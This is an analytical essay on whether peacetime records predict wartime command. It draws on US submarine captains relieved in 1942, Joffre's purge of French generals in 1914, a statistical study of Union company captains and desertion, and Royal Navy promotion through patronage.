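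Two generals who had not failed in battle also lost appointments because of concerns about relations with allies. In the summer of 1942 Marshall proposed Major General Robert Richardson to command a new American corps under MacArthur, then cancelled the appointment because he became convinced that Richardson would work badly with officers of another nation. The Marshall Foundation's *Facets of Command* (2014) describes this case and the removal of General Greely that same year. Greely's plans for the Persian Corridor, the supply route through Iran, had gone further than the cooperating governments would accept.

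Ricks's claim about incentives is the most important part of his case but has the least evidence. The Army of 1944 differed from the Army in Vietnam or Iraq in much more than its willingness to dismiss generals. In its conventional war, a superior could see within weeks whether a division was advancing, but success in the later wars was much harder to recognise, as the reviewer in Armed Forces Journal points out. A better test would compare similar units in the same war with and without a change of commander, as some statistical studies have tried to do.

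### Dismissals since January 2025

Removing generals has become a political issue again in the United States. Just Security lists 25 senior officers who lost their posts or left early between January 2025 and June 2026, among them the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the Army and the Navy, and General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the Army's forces in Europe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described his aims as lethality, meritocracy, accountability, standards and readiness. The Just Security article accepts combat effectiveness as the standard but argues that the removals damage it, because experience in war takes decades to build. It compares them with Stalin's purge of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938, which removed 13 of 15 army commanders before the disastrous war against Finland, though it concedes that the motives and scale were very different. The Defense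 Department has given few reasons for individual removals, so outsiders cannot check whether it has removed the weaker commanders. The article counts some 900 years of service among the officers, but long service doesn't show that they were good commanders, and Craig's board refused to consider it. Removing several of the others listed, including the military lawyers, the chief of chaplains and the head of the health agency, would affect fighting only indirectly.

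## Counts of whole groups: submarine captains in 1942 and French generals in 1914

Researchers have to count everyone who held command when the fighting began, including the many whom nobody has written about, to learn how often failure follows a good peacetime record, because case histories cannot show this.

Marshall's generals are awkward for this purpose because the Army replaced so many of them before they reached combat. Two other groups went to war largely unchanged from peacetime: the captains of American submarines in the Pacific in December 1941 and the French generals of August 1914. The submarine captains, usually lieutenant commanders, are easier to compare with one another. They did the same job with the same kind of torpedo, they reported on every patrol, and after the war analysts could check their claims against Japanese losses.

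### What the pre-war exercises rewarded

Before the war, the US Navy expected its submarines to scout for the battle fleet and ambush enemy warships. Hoffman, in *The American Wolf Packs*, describes the annual fleet exercises as unscripted contests with umpires and candid discussions afterwards, and thinks they taught the Navy a great deal about aviation. The main lesson for submarines was that aircraft could find them easily, and commanders concluded that a submarine must above all stay hidden. As war approached, the squadron commander in the Asiatic Fleet, the small American fleet based at Manila, threatened to relieve any captain whose periscope was even sighted in an exercise.

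A captain could stay hidden by attacking by sound from deep underwater. The crew listened for the target, and he fired on its bearing without raising his periscope. A bearing gives a ship's direction but not its distance, and Hoffman doubts that the method was much use with the equipment of the time. But it was safer for a captain's career, because he could lose his command for showing his periscope in an exercise but not for missing the target.

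The exercises also left out much of what the war would require. The Navy did not practise night attacks, which it considered unsafe, although German submarines were already succeeding with them in the Atlantic. It hardly ever fired live torpedoes, so a generation of crews never heard one explode.

An analysis by a retired submarine commander, published by the Naval Submarine League, describes the kind of officer who prospered under these rules. Captains competed largely on how they, their crews and their boats looked. Some therefore took charge of every task personally, which looked impressive on a short exercise but exhausted them on a long patrol. Captain Mike Sellers, who served through the change from peace to war, remembered men who checked everything twice, went by the book and never took a chance. He was recalling this long afterwards and may have exaggerated the contrast with wartime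 captains like himself, but his account fits the incentives that Hoffman describes.

Rear Admiral Thomas Withers took over the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor in January 1941 and tried to make training more realistic. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he recalls that submarines seldom dived below 100 feet in peacetime and went to their test depth of 250 to 300 feet only once every two or three years. He ordered a dive to test depth on every trip out of harbour. He also suspended the rules for target practice, increased torpedo firing and sent boats on long practice patrols. By June 1941 he had to cut back the firing because the base could not overhaul enough torpedoes.

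Withers wanted his captains to take aircraft seriously, so he had planes drop firecracker bombs on any submarine they spotted. This was more realistic than the old exercises, but it gave captains another reason to stay out of sight. A Naval Submarine League paper argues that captains greatly exaggerated the danger from aircraft in the first months of the war.

### How the habits worked in war

When Japan attacked in December 1941, the Asiatic Fleet had twenty-nine submarines, which Commander John Wilkes directed for most of the campaign that followed. Ransom, an independent historian of the campaign, thinks senior officers made a major mistake on its first day by urging captains to be careful. One told them, "Don't try to go out there and win the Congressional Medal of Honor", and said their crews were worth more than anything else.

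Two weeks later the main Japanese invasion convoy reached Lingayen Gulf in the Philippines. The submarine *Stingray* reported it but did not attack. Wilkes ordered several boats to the gulf and urged them to be aggressive, but Japanese escorts detected them and drove off all except *S-38*, which got in and sank one ship. By the end of December, American submarines had sunk three Japanese ships in all.

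Captains dropped some of their peacetime habits in combat. Wilkes had urged them to attack by sound, but according to his own action report they did so in less than 7 per cent of the Asiatic Fleet's attacks between December 1941 and March 1942. Ransom calls it a myth that the submarine force relied mainly on sound attacks. Most captains apparently distrusted the method and used the periscope once they faced real targets. Hoffman's account is therefore more reliable on the captains' training than on their conduct in combat.

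Other habits lasted longer. Captains stayed deep during the day, as ordered, where they could detect few ships and moved slowly between patrol areas. At night they had to surface to charge their batteries, and they met Japanese escorts whose crews had trained hard for night fighting. The Asiatic Fleet's boats had not made long practice patrols. One captain reported after his first patrol that two or three weeks was about as much as a crew could stand, but later crews stayed out for fifty or sixty days.

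Some of the caution was useful. *Plunger*, one of the first submarines sent to the Japanese coast, was on the surface off Tokyo Bay when a destroyer nearly caught it. The captain dived straight to test depth, as Withers had taught, and the boat survived.

### About 40 reliefs, or 29

The usual account of what happened next comes from Clay Blair's *Silent Victory* (1975), which says that in 1942 the three Pacific submarine commands relieved "about 40" of 135 captains (almost 30 per cent) for poor health, battle fatigue or failure to sink ships, "mostly the last". Retellings have changed this to a third of all captains, removed for timidity.

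In *The First Skipper Problem*, Junge, a Navy captain who taught at the Naval War College, checked this against patrol data and lists of commanding officers. Junge could confirm 29 reliefs for cause among 131 captains, or 22 per cent.

| Reason for relief | Captains |
|---|---|
| Poor patrols | 14 |
| Physical or mental health, including captains who asked to go | 10 |
| Bad planning or bad luck | 3 |
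| Not recorded | 2 |

So only about one captain in nine lost his command for poor patrols. Junge's total includes at least one relief from December 1941, so the gap between his count and Blair's for 1942 alone is slightly wider than it looks. But Junge's 29 is better read as a minimum, because he counted only reliefs he could identify in the records, and a superior could spare a man embarrassment by moving him to another post without giving a reason. Blair interviewed many veterans and may have heard of such cases, though he identified only 29 of his 40 clearly enough for Junge to trace.

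The ten health cases also bear on whether peacetime performance carried over to war. Lieutenant Commander Joseph Callaghan took *Porpoise* out of Manila in December 1941 after a frantic refit, and wrote in his patrol report that he would not have fired one badly aimed shot if he had been in full possession of his faculties. He told Blair that he had everything a wartime captain needed except stamina. He was not timid, but his peacetime record had not revealed the weakness that ended his command. The health cases and the poor patrols together account for 24 captains, or 18 per cent.

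Junge and Hoffman disagree about how many patrols these men made. Junge gives almost 200 for the first year of the war, of which 76 produced no attack and 64 produced at least one confirmed sinking. Hoffman gives 350 by the end of 1942, with 180 ships sunk. Both say they are counting the Pacific Fleet, but Junge may count only boats from Pearl Harbor, while Hoffman may also count those based in the Philippines and Australia. Two hundred patrols would average only one and a half for each of Junge's 131 captains, which seems too few because some of them made four, so the larger total is more plausible for the whole force. Dividing Junge's 14 reliefs by his 76 patrols without an attack would be a mistake, because the two numbers probably cover different groups of boats.

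Junge also writes that a submarine had a one-in-three chance of firing a torpedo on a patrol, but by his own figures the chance was about three in five. One in three is roughly the chance that a submarine sank something.

Those figures show how easily luck could end a command. If all the captains had been equally good and each patrol had a 32 per cent chance of a sinking, almost half of the captains would still have had no sinkings after two patrols, and nearly a third would have had none after three. A superior looking at two or three patrols could not reliably tell a poor captain from an unlucky one by sinkings alone. He could learn more by reading how the captain had handled his chances, as Wilkes and his staff tried to do. In the Asiatic Fleet's first campaign Wilkes relieved eight captains: four for lack of results, three at their own request and one on medical grounds. An officer who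 served there said that every relieved captain he knew of had deserved it.

### Morton and the other relieved captains

Junge's best argument rests on what the relieved men did later. Of the more than 700 submarine captains in the whole war, he identifies 60 who were relieved, and 25 of those commanded again, in submarines or surface ships. Five of the 14 relieved for poor patrols in 1941 and 1942 commanded submarines again. Edward Hannon, relieved from *S-43* for "not producing", later commanded *Dolphin* for almost two years.

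The most famous of them is Dudley "Mush" Morton. In 1942 his division commander, Captain John Haines, relieved him from *Dolphin*, saying that the boat was filthy and that Morton was not competent to fix it. Morton agreed about the boat and reportedly told his second-in-command that it was a death trap. Another senior officer, who knew Morton largely because both had played football at the Naval Academy, rescued his career. Within months Morton had command of *Wahoo*. In less than a year he earned four Navy Crosses, the second-highest American award for valour, and a place near the top of the post-war rankings for ships sunk. *Wahoo* was lost with all hands on his fifth patrol in command.

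Morton's case shows that relieving a captain could be a badly mistaken judgment of how he would later perform. Haines had complained about the state of the boat, not about timidity, so the case does not show that a captain who shrank from attacking could later become bold. Morton also got his second chance through an old friendship, so other equally able captains may never have received one.

Marvin Kennedy, whom Morton replaced in *Wahoo*, lost command of the boat for not being aggressive enough, though he received a Silver Star for the same patrol. He went on to command a destroyer and earned a second Silver Star. Morton Mumma lost command of *Sailfish* in December 1941 after his first attack, on two destroyers, drew nearly two dozen depth charges. Blair says he "went to pieces" and handed control to his second-in-command. Mumma later led the motor torpedo boats in the southwest Pacific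 for about a year.

These later careers make it hard to believe that the men were simply cowards or fools, but many of them served in surface ships, where a captain does not spend two months confined in a boat that may be under attack for hours. Donald McGregor's case is a more direct test because he was given a second submarine, *Seahorse*, after his relief from *Gar*. He lost that command after one patrol, when his second-in-command complained that he was failing in his duty. He later commanded a transport and retired as a rear admiral, so the Navy evidently still valued him, though it had twice found him unsuitable for submarines.

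Junge also points out that four of the 14 captains relieved for poor patrols had received the Navy Cross for those same patrols. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Withers admits that some early Navy Crosses rewarded performances below the standard the Navy required later. He says he wanted to raise morale and had no lesser medal to give.

Junge concludes that the early captains were probably mostly doing what they had been trained and ordered to do. This is a convincing explanation of the poor average. Blair himself put most of the blame for 1942 on a failure of imagination among the admirals, though people who repeat his figure of 40 tend to leave this out. But training that all the captains shared cannot explain the differences between them. Three captains made patrols with ten or more attacks in 1942, after the same peacetime career as the men who made none. Perhaps they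 differed in temperament or had better patrol areas, but it is not obvious that anyone had seen the difference in an exercise.

### The torpedoes

Faulty torpedoes are the largest confounder in judging these captains. The standard Mark XIV torpedo had three defects, each of which hid the next. HistoryNet describes how the submarine force found them.

The torpedo ran too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance, which designed it, reported an error of only four feet in February 1942 and blamed the crews for their misses. A few months later Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had taken over from Wilkes in Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net. One set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25 feet. The Bureau objected to his method, then repeated the test and got the same result. On 1 August it told the fleet that the torpedo ran 10 to 12 feet deeper than set. Its engineers had moved the valve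 that sensed water pressure into the tapering tail, where it gave a false reading. The instrument they used to check the valve happened to be wrong by the same amount.

Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded too early or not at all. The Mark VI exploder was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel. That field varies with a ship's position on the earth, and the Bureau had tested the device off New England. Water also leaked into the exploder. The Germans, who had a similar problem, had switched off their magnetic exploders by mid-1941, but Lockwood did not switch off his until 24 July 1943.

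On the same day the submarine *Tinosa* ran into the third defect. Its captain, L. R. Daspit, fired fifteen torpedoes at a large tanker. Only two exploded, a hurried pair that struck at a slant as the ship turned away, and they stopped it. He fired the last nine carefully, from an ideal position directly to one side of the tanker, and none exploded. Lockwood's men later dropped dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plates. When the warheads hit the plate squarely, seven out of ten failed, because the shock jammed the firing pin against its guides. When the plate was set at 45 degrees, the failure rate was half as high.

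The better a captain carried out the attack he had learned in training, the more likely his torpedo was to fail on contact, so anyone judging him by sinkings would have marked him down for doing it correctly. HistoryNet overstates the problem when it says the torpedoes were at least 70 per cent unreliable for eighteen months. The tests found that rate for one defect, and only in square hits.

Even captains bold enough to make ten or more attacks on a patrol sank fewer ships per attack early in the war. In the three such patrols of 1942, they sank 13 ships in 35 attacks, or 37 per hundred. In the eleven of 1944, they sank 65 in 120, or 54 per hundred. Better torpedoes must explain part of the rise, and radar and experience probably explain some too. Vice Admiral Robert Rice, a successful wartime captain, told the Naval Submarine League's author that he had no doubt the early captains' lack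 of success stemmed mainly from the torpedoes. He also thought that he himself, at over forty, had been too old for the job.

The defects explain misses better than they explain patrols on which nobody fired. A captain who had watched several good shots fail might well have become reluctant to risk his boat for another, as a writer for the Naval Submarine League suggests, but that could hardly have affected his first patrol. By Junge's figures, 38 per cent of patrols in the first year produced no attack, compared with about 28 per cent of Pacific patrols over the whole war. The early captains were somewhat less likely to attack, or had fewer chances to, but the difference is smaller than their reputation suggests.

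### Joffre's removals in 1914

The French army removed generals faster and in greater numbers than the US Navy removed captains. On 20 August 1914 the Germans began to defeat the five French armies in turn, in the Battle of the Frontiers. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* puts French casualties at 200,000 within a few days. General Joseph Joffre, the commander-in-chief, was dismissing generals even during the retreat. *Limoger*, the French verb for sacking someone, comes from the town of Limoges, in the region where many of the dismissed generals had to live.

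Rocolle's *L'hécatombe des généraux* (1980), a book-length study of this purge, covers 180 generals who lost their commands during the war. Most accounts now give the number as 162, but they differ on the period it covers. Franc's *Les généraux de 1915* gives it for August and September 1914, while The Irish Times' *Profile* of Joffre gives it for the first five months of the war. History of War's *Joseph Joffre, 1852-1931* breaks down the early removals by level of command. Old Tom's *Marshal Joffre* (2014), a reader's summary of a book by the French military engineer André Bourachot, gives the highest figure.

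| Figure | Period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 army, 7 corps and 34 division commanders | Before the Battle of the Marne in September 1914 | History of War |
| 162 generals | August and September 1914 | Franc |
| 162 generals | First five months | The Irish Times |
| 180 generals | The whole war | Rocolle |
| About 80 per cent of generals | First two years | Old Tom |

The first row adds up to 44. If 162 is right, most of the other generals must have commanded brigades, held posts outside the fighting divisions, or been removed after the Marne. The 80 per cent cannot refer to dismissals in the same sense as the other rows, and may include every general who left his post for any reason.

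The field armies had about 450 posts for generals, so 162 removals would be 36 per cent. Franc also compares the army's lists of commanders for 3 August 1914 and 1 February 1915. Only three army commanders, six corps commanders and 21 division commanders held the same command on both dates. Not all the others had failed, because they include generals who were dead, wounded or promoted. Ferdinand Foch, for example, left his corps because his counter-attack near Nancy in August won him command of the new Ninth Army, according to the Western Front Association's *Prominent French Commanders on the Western Front*.

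Only a few of these generals had fought in a European war, as very junior officers in 1870, but the French count is still not a clean test of peacetime promotion. Old Tom reports that the army needed about 420 generals in 1914, had only 340, and filled the gap with reservists, some of them in their sixties. None of the counts separates reservists from active generals, though a reservist's removal is little evidence of how well the army chose its active generals. Politics had also influenced promotion. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, lists the Affaire des Fiches among the crises that preceded Joffre's appointment in 1911. In that scandal, the War Ministry was found to have kept secret files on officers' religion and politics and used them in deciding promotions. Where a good record partly reflected an officer's opinions, it is not surprising that it failed to predict success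 in battle.

The replacements were younger, and the average age of French generals fell by about six years between August 1914 and March 1915. The army now promoted men one level at a time, based on what they had done in the war. Joffre gave many of the replacements temporary rank, so that a colonel could command a brigade, or a brigadier a division, and return to his old rank after the war if he proved unsuitable. Émile Fayolle took over a division in August 1914 while still a brigadier, and then a corps, but received permanent rank as a general of division only when he was about to command an army in early 1916.

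Youth had practical advantages. A division's staff had only six or seven officers, so its commander wrote all his own orders. Adolphe Guillaumat told his wife that he left his headquarters between five and six each morning, toured the front until evening, and got up around midnight to write the next day's orders. Franc says that most of the generals who lost their posts in 1915 were worn out rather than incompetent.

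The French won the Battle of the Marne within weeks of the first removals, but some of the dismissed generals might have won it too, because Joffre had by then moved troops to his left wing. The three German armies there had 24½ divisions, and the Allies facing them had nearly twice as many.

### Scapegoats for the plan

On 24 August, the day after the last of the defeats, Joffre wrote to the Minister of War that his corps had not shown the expected "offensive qualities" despite their superior numbers. Theatrum Belli rejects both claims, arguing that the French did not outnumber the Germans and that the plan was bad. In February 1914 Joffre had told his army commanders that he meant to attack with all his forces. In mid-August his staff officer Henri Berthelot persuaded him to extend the attack to the whole front before they knew where the main German force was. Berthelot assumed that German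 divisions could march no more than 25 kilometres a day, but they covered 45.

The record of Édouard de Castelnau's army supports the case against the plan. The Germans beat it badly on 20 August when it attacked as ordered, but four days later, under the same general, it defeated the Germans who were pursuing it. Theatrum Belli relies heavily on Castelnau's papers and plainly favours him. Defending is also easier than attacking, so his success does not prove that every other French general was competent.

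Three of Joffre's five original army commanders, Castelnau, Charles Lanrezac and Pierre Ruffey, had objected to the plan before the war. Lanrezac's written objections were later found still sealed in their envelope. Joffre removed Lanrezac and Ruffey but kept Castelnau and the two who had not objected. One of those two, Fernand de Langle de Cary, kept his army even though the Germans had beaten him on the same day as Ruffey, in the same Ardennes forests.

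Five cases prove little, and Joffre had other grounds for removing generals. 1914-1918-online says he removed Lanrezac "because of his independent mind", but also that Lanrezac got on badly with Sir John French, the neighbouring British commander, with whom he had to cooperate. After the war Lanrezac published a book attacking Joffre's failure to foresee the German advance through Belgium, though he is said to have grown more sympathetic to Joffre's side shortly before his death. The evidence supports the limited charge that Joffre blamed his subordinates for defeats that his plan made likely. It does not show how many of the 162 were good generals.

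Joffre was more patient with his own staff. Berthelot kept his post and went on to command a corps. According to Theatrum Belli, he learned from his mistakes and served very well later in the war. Some dismissed generals also got another chance. Those who lost their posts in 1915 joined a reserve of commanders, which the army drew on as needed. Maurice Sarrail, who had replaced Ruffey, lost command of the same army in July 1915 after failures in the Argonne. Sarrail had powerful friends in the Radical party, so before removing him Joffre ordered a formal inquiry by a general known to share Sarrail's politics. By the end of the year Sarrail had secured the command at Salonika, in Greece, where Franc thinks he did little to distinguish himself.

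### What a relief rate measures

By the end of 1942 superiors had removed roughly one submarine captain in five. The French removed more than one general in three within months, and the Americans removed about one division commander in ten during the Second World War. Each figure reflects both how the commanders performed and how their superiors judged them, so the figures don't show that French generals were three times as likely to fail as American ones.

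We cannot tell from the relief rate alone how many captains were unfit, because the rate also depends on which captains their superiors chose to remove. Suppose 20 of a hundred captains are unfit for war. If their superiors remove 14 of the 20, and also remove 8 of the 80 good captains by mistake, the relief rate is 22 per cent. Now suppose 40 are unfit, and the superiors remove 20 of them and only 2 of the 60 good ones. The rate is again 22 per cent, but peacetime selection has done twice as badly.

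Superiors applied different standards to different captains. Junge counts 114 American submarine patrols in the Atlantic, of which only five sank a ship, and no captain there is known to have lost his command for unproductive patrols. Nobody expected many sinkings in an ocean with few enemy merchant ships. Groundings are easier to compare, and their consequences for captains varied just as much. Francis Brown ran *S-39* onto a reef so hard that the crew had to abandon the submarine, and he then received another. William Wylie lost his command after grounding *Scorpion* in 1943.

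An officer's removal from command can also reflect an opinion formed before the war. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had never thought much of Captain Walter Doyle, who took over its submarines from Wilkes on 1 December 1941. Hart gave the command back to Wilkes on 10 December, two days after the fighting began, remarking that it was no time for a "green boss". Doyle may well have been the wrong man for the job, but two days was hardly enough time to show it.

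## Statistical studies of who led well in war

Economists have tried to measure how well officers lead by counting events such as desertions and the surrender of enemy ships, and comparing thousands of officers. Unlike the rate at which officers are relieved of command, these counts do not depend on a superior's opinion.

The study most directly relevant to whether good leadership carries over into battle is *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025). It used the records of 2.2 million soldiers to find out whether Union captains, who each led a company of up to a hundred men, kept their men together in battle if they had done so in quiet weeks.

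### Captains whom their own men elected

The Union army needed more than 24,000 officers, and the regular army had only about a thousand. The states raised companies locally, and the men usually elected their own captain. Wealth and political influence helped candidates in the early elections. A company normally had to keep a bad captain until he died, was severely wounded, was promoted or reached the end of his enlistment.

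A captain had few ways to force men to stay. About 220,000 soldiers deserted, many because of bad food, poor pay, disease in camp or homesickness rather than battle. The army executed only 147 deserters, partly because it did not want to discourage new volunteers. Keeping a company together therefore depended a good deal on the captain himself.

### Scoring a captain in quiet weeks

Ferrara and colleagues used the rosters that each state compiled after the war, which record when every soldier joined and left and his reason for leaving. From these they built a weekly record of 8,537 companies, with almost 1.3 million entries. The average company had 68 men, lost nearly six of them to desertion and had three or four captains during its service.

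They then removed every week in which a company fought a battle or skirmish or had a man killed in action, about 8 per cent of the total. For the remaining weeks they estimated this equation:

*deserters in the week = captain + colonel + make-up of the company + calendar week + unexplained remainder*

The model uses the inverse hyperbolic sine of the number of deserters, which behaves much like a logarithm but can handle the many weeks when nobody deserted. It adjusts for the company's size and type, how many of the men came from the same county or had the same nationality, and how many shared the captain's county or nationality. It also adjusts for the calendar week, to allow for anything that affected the whole army at once, such as a hard winter. Each captain's score is what remains after these adjustments, and a high score means that fewer of his men deserted than one would expect from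 a company like his in those weeks.

Economists use the same method to judge teachers by their pupils' progress. A familiar weakness is that the score may reflect the group rather than its leader. Only about 2 per cent of the captains moved to another company, so the researchers could rarely compare one captain's results with two sets of soldiers. They instead compared successive captains of the same company. These captains should have had similar scores if the scores mostly reflected the soldiers, but a captain's score was unrelated to his predecessor's.

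### What the scores went with

The researchers found many of the captains in the censuses of 1860 and 1870 and in biographies published after the war, and compared the scores with what these sources record. A standard deviation here is roughly the difference between an average captain and one better than five-sixths of the others.

| Compared with the captain's score | Captains | Result |
|---|---|---|
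| Wealth, occupation, age, literacy, city residence and managerial experience in 1860 | 10,742 | No useful relation |
| Usual income of his occupation in 1870 | 6,900 | About 7 per cent higher for each standard deviation |
| The word "hero" or a related word in his biography | 6,006 | 1.2 percentage points more likely for each standard deviation, from an average of 0.7 per cent |
| Promotion above captain | 6,006 | No significant relation |

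The income result is good evidence that the score measures something about the captain, because the better captains had not held better-paid occupations before the war and their soldiers did no better than others afterwards. The biographies are weaker evidence, because an average of 0.7 per cent is only about forty men.

Ferrara and colleagues tested whether leaders' age was related to their quality and found no relation. That result is a better guide than their conclusion, which describes effective leaders as "older". Van Dam (2026) repeats the description in *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that’s a problem*, a newspaper column about the study.

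The army's failure to promote the better captains fits historians' accounts of its haphazard promotions, but it does not prove that the army chose badly. A major or colonel needs skills beyond keeping a hundred men from running away, and the study did not measure those.

### Nineteen battles

The researchers also looked at 19 of the war's bloodiest land battles, including Shiloh, Antietam and Gettysburg. They counted deserters each day from a week before each battle to a week after, and compared companies that fought in the battle with companies that were elsewhere. Desertions jumped on the day of the battle, stayed high for two more days and then returned to normal.

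Over those three days, desertions rose by 4.3 per cent in companies whose captains had scored below the median in quiet weeks, and by 2.5 per cent in those whose captains had scored above it. The two groups had behaved alike before the battles. If captains made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred.

The comparison is more reliable than the percentages. The average rise of 2.9 per cent comes from the transformed count of deserters, so it is not a share of the men, though Ferrara and colleagues treat it as three men lost from a full company of a hundred. Another of their tests, on individual soldiers, is easier to interpret. On average, 3.9 per cent of soldiers deserted on the main day of a battle, and men under an above-median captain were 1.6 percentage points less likely to do so.

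The main score uses all of a captain's quiet weeks, including those after a battle, so it is not strictly a forecast. If a captain led badly at Antietam, for example, his men might have lost trust in him and deserted from camp that winter. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only the weeks before a captain's first battle with his company. This discarded 65 per cent of the data, but they report that their results held.

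They also tried to show that the captain caused the difference, using cases in which a captain died in battle and a better one replaced him. Such deaths suit this test because they are close to random. Desertions in the company's next battle fell by about 7 per cent for each standard deviation of improvement in the captain. However, the researchers left out companies whose new captain was worse, so chance did not entirely decide which companies they compared.

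Ferrara and colleagues measured distances on 125 battle maps to check whether better captains had prevented desertion by keeping their men away from the enemy. Regiments with better captains were no farther from the nearest Confederates. The maps show regiments of about ten companies, so they would not reveal a single captain who hung back. But regiments with better captains had more men killed and were more likely to lose a captain. The researchers conclude that good captains led by example. More men may also have died because fewer had run away.

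### How far the result reaches

Ferrara's study shows that a count of deserters in camp could have been used to predict, better than guessing, which companies would hold together in battle. His remark in Van Dam's column that "you can't really predict who is going to do well under pressure" is true only of predictions made from the facts in the 1860 census.

The two findings are compatible because the census recorded what a man owned and did for a living, while the count of deserters reflected how he led these particular soldiers. The study measured desertion both in camp and in battle, so it shows that a captain's ability to keep men from deserting carried over from one to the other. It does not show that good order in camp predicted clever tactics.

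Most of the captains were civilians without military experience, so they had no peacetime record like those of Marshall's generals. Ferrara and colleagues could not test whether efficiency reports or school results predict anything, because hardly any of these men had them. Even in the quiet weeks, the men were living in a wartime camp, facing disease and the prospect of battle, which is much closer to combat than a peacetime garrison or a classroom at Leavenworth.

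Commanding a company is also very different from commanding an army. In the study, captains explained more of the variation in desertion than colonels or generals did. Van Dam puts a captain's influence at more than three times that of any general, and infers that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than the reverse. That does not follow, because an army can lose without anyone deserting. At Fredericksburg, the problem was Burnside's repeated orders to attack the stone wall, which his brigades carried out.

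### Promotion and patronage in the Royal Navy

Unlike the Union army, the eighteenth-century Royal Navy promoted officers who fought well. In *Patronage for Productivity*, the economists Voth and Xu (2019) followed 5,848 naval officers between 1690 and 1849, using a database maintained by naval enthusiasts, which they checked against standard reference works. They counted the enemy ships each officer captured or sank and the actions he took part in.

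The most important promotion was to post-captain, the rank that gave an officer command of a larger ship. After that he rose by strict seniority. An officer waiting for this promotion had about an 8 per cent chance of getting it each year, and each capture, sinking or action on his record added about 5 percentage points.

Family connections helped too. Voth and Xu counted an officer as connected if a family tree linked him, within 16 steps, to either of the two men at the top of the navy, the First Lord of the Admiralty and the Admiral of the Fleet. The results were similar with somewhat stricter and looser limits. Politics often changed who held these posts, so an officer could gain or lose a connection without doing anything himself.

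Connected and unconnected officers had fought about equally well before their promotion. Afterwards, the connected officers had 0.126 more captures, sinkings or actions a year than the unconnected ones, when the average was only 0.177. This is surprising if patronage means giving jobs to undeserving relatives.

Voth and Xu explain the effect of family ties on promotion with a simple model. An admiral may favour a relative out of family feeling, which makes his choices worse. But he also knows the relative better than he knows a stranger, so he can judge more accurately whether the relative succeeded through skill or luck. If better knowledge outweighs favouritism, connected officers will be better on average than unconnected ones.

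Powerful relatives also hand out better opportunities, and connected officers were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a ship after promotion. That alone does not explain the difference in performance, which remained when Voth and Xu looked only at officers who had ships, when they allowed for the ship itself, and when the relative had left office.

The study's most useful comparison is among connected officers only. Some became post-captains while a relative was in charge. Others were passed over by that relative and became post-captains later under someone else. The two groups had similar fighting records before promotion, but the officers promoted by a relative did better afterwards. The admirals apparently knew something about their relatives that did not appear in the count of captures and actions.

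Most of the 172 fights between single ships were chance meetings, so a patron could not easily arrange a favourable one. Connected officers were 23 percentage points more likely to win, and the difference did not depend on the number of guns. They lost about as often as the others, but fewer of their fights ended without a result. Voth and Xu think these officers were more willing to keep fighting until one side won. American admirals found a similar quality missing in some submarine captains in 1942.

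Not every patron chose well. Voth and Xu compared 49 pairings of First Lord and Admiral of the Fleet. Where the pair had favoured relatives regardless of merit, the connected officers they promoted fought worse. Promotions followed merit more closely during major wars, and officers promoted then performed better. Voth and Xu suggest that admirals had a stronger reason to choose well when they might lose a war. Admirals also had more fighting by which to judge officers in wartime, and none in peacetime.

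These results therefore mainly concern whether earlier success in battle predicts later success. Britain was at war for about one year in three in the eighteenth century, so many officers had fought before they were considered for promotion to post-captain. None of Marshall's generals had a similar combat record from the 1920s or 1930s.

Voth and Xu, in *Legacy on Deck*, find that family background, which is known before an officer fights, predicted performance in the navy. The sons of naval officers captured about a third more enemy ships than other officers did. Better ships and assignments do not explain the difference, and it holds even for sons whose patron had died. In the Union army, wealth and occupation did not predict performance, but the 1860 census could not show whether a captain had grown up around soldiers. A father's profession may also matter more when the son enters the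 same one.

### How superiors judge their subordinates

Voth and Xu's admirals had to find out which officers were good. In *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, Wagstaff (2017) studies the same problem for senior commanders in the American army, who want to identify incompetent generals but cannot watch them all.

He starts with a mathematical model in which the commander learns about each subordinate partly from the others. They may tell the truth, but may also blame a colleague for a defeat or try to get him dismissed for their own advantage. Their honesty depends partly on how hard it is for the commander to replace someone, presumably because there is little point in reporting a bad general who will stay anyway. The commander also has to choose between hearing from many subordinates, whose information may be imprecise, and relying on a few who know more.

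For the Second World War, Wagstaff tested the model on case histories, including Kasserine and Mark Clark's campaign in Italy. For Korea and Vietnam, he used statistics to test whether poor results made commanders more likely to be demoted, rating the performance of nine American divisions in Korea and of seven divisions and a brigade in Vietnam. The Korea analysis also accounted for personal connections to Douglas MacArthur, and the Vietnam analysis for whether the commander had attended West Point.

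Wagstaff concludes that senior commanders judge their subordinates better when those subordinates are generally weak and easier to replace. He calls MacArthur's leadership toxic but thinks that commanders in Vietnam assessed their subordinates effectively. This conflicts with Ricks, who describes Vietnam as the war in which generals stopped holding one another to account. Both could be partly right, since a commander can know who is performing badly and still dismiss very few people.

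Judging generals accurately is useful only if replacing the bad ones improves results. Wagstaff also compared changes of commander with how divisions performed, but his main conclusions are about judging generals. In a later article, *Organizing evaluation* (2019), he argues that competent leaders affect battles by making sure that troops carry out the plan properly and by reacting quickly when conditions change. He also wrote *Leadership and Military Effectiveness* (2018) with his adviser, Dan Reiter.

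Ricks's case for relieving generals quickly depends on the same point. A New York Journal of Books review of his book, *The Generals*, objects that he assumes relieving generals works but never proves it. Improvement after a relief doesn't prove it, because a division that has just had its worst month will often do better the next month under any commander.

### Agreement and conflict with the case histories

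George McClellan's failure probably doesn't contradict the captains study's finding that conduct in quiet weeks carried over to battle, because he would probably have scored well by its measure. His soldiers adored him in camp and fought hard for him in the Seven Days. He failed at estimating the enemy and deciding whether to attack, neither of which can be measured by counting deserters.

In both the statistics and the case histories, a commander's background was a poor predictor of how well he led in war. Nobody would have picked Grant to lead an army in 1861 based on his wealth and occupation, and McLain's schooling was just as poor a guide in 1944.

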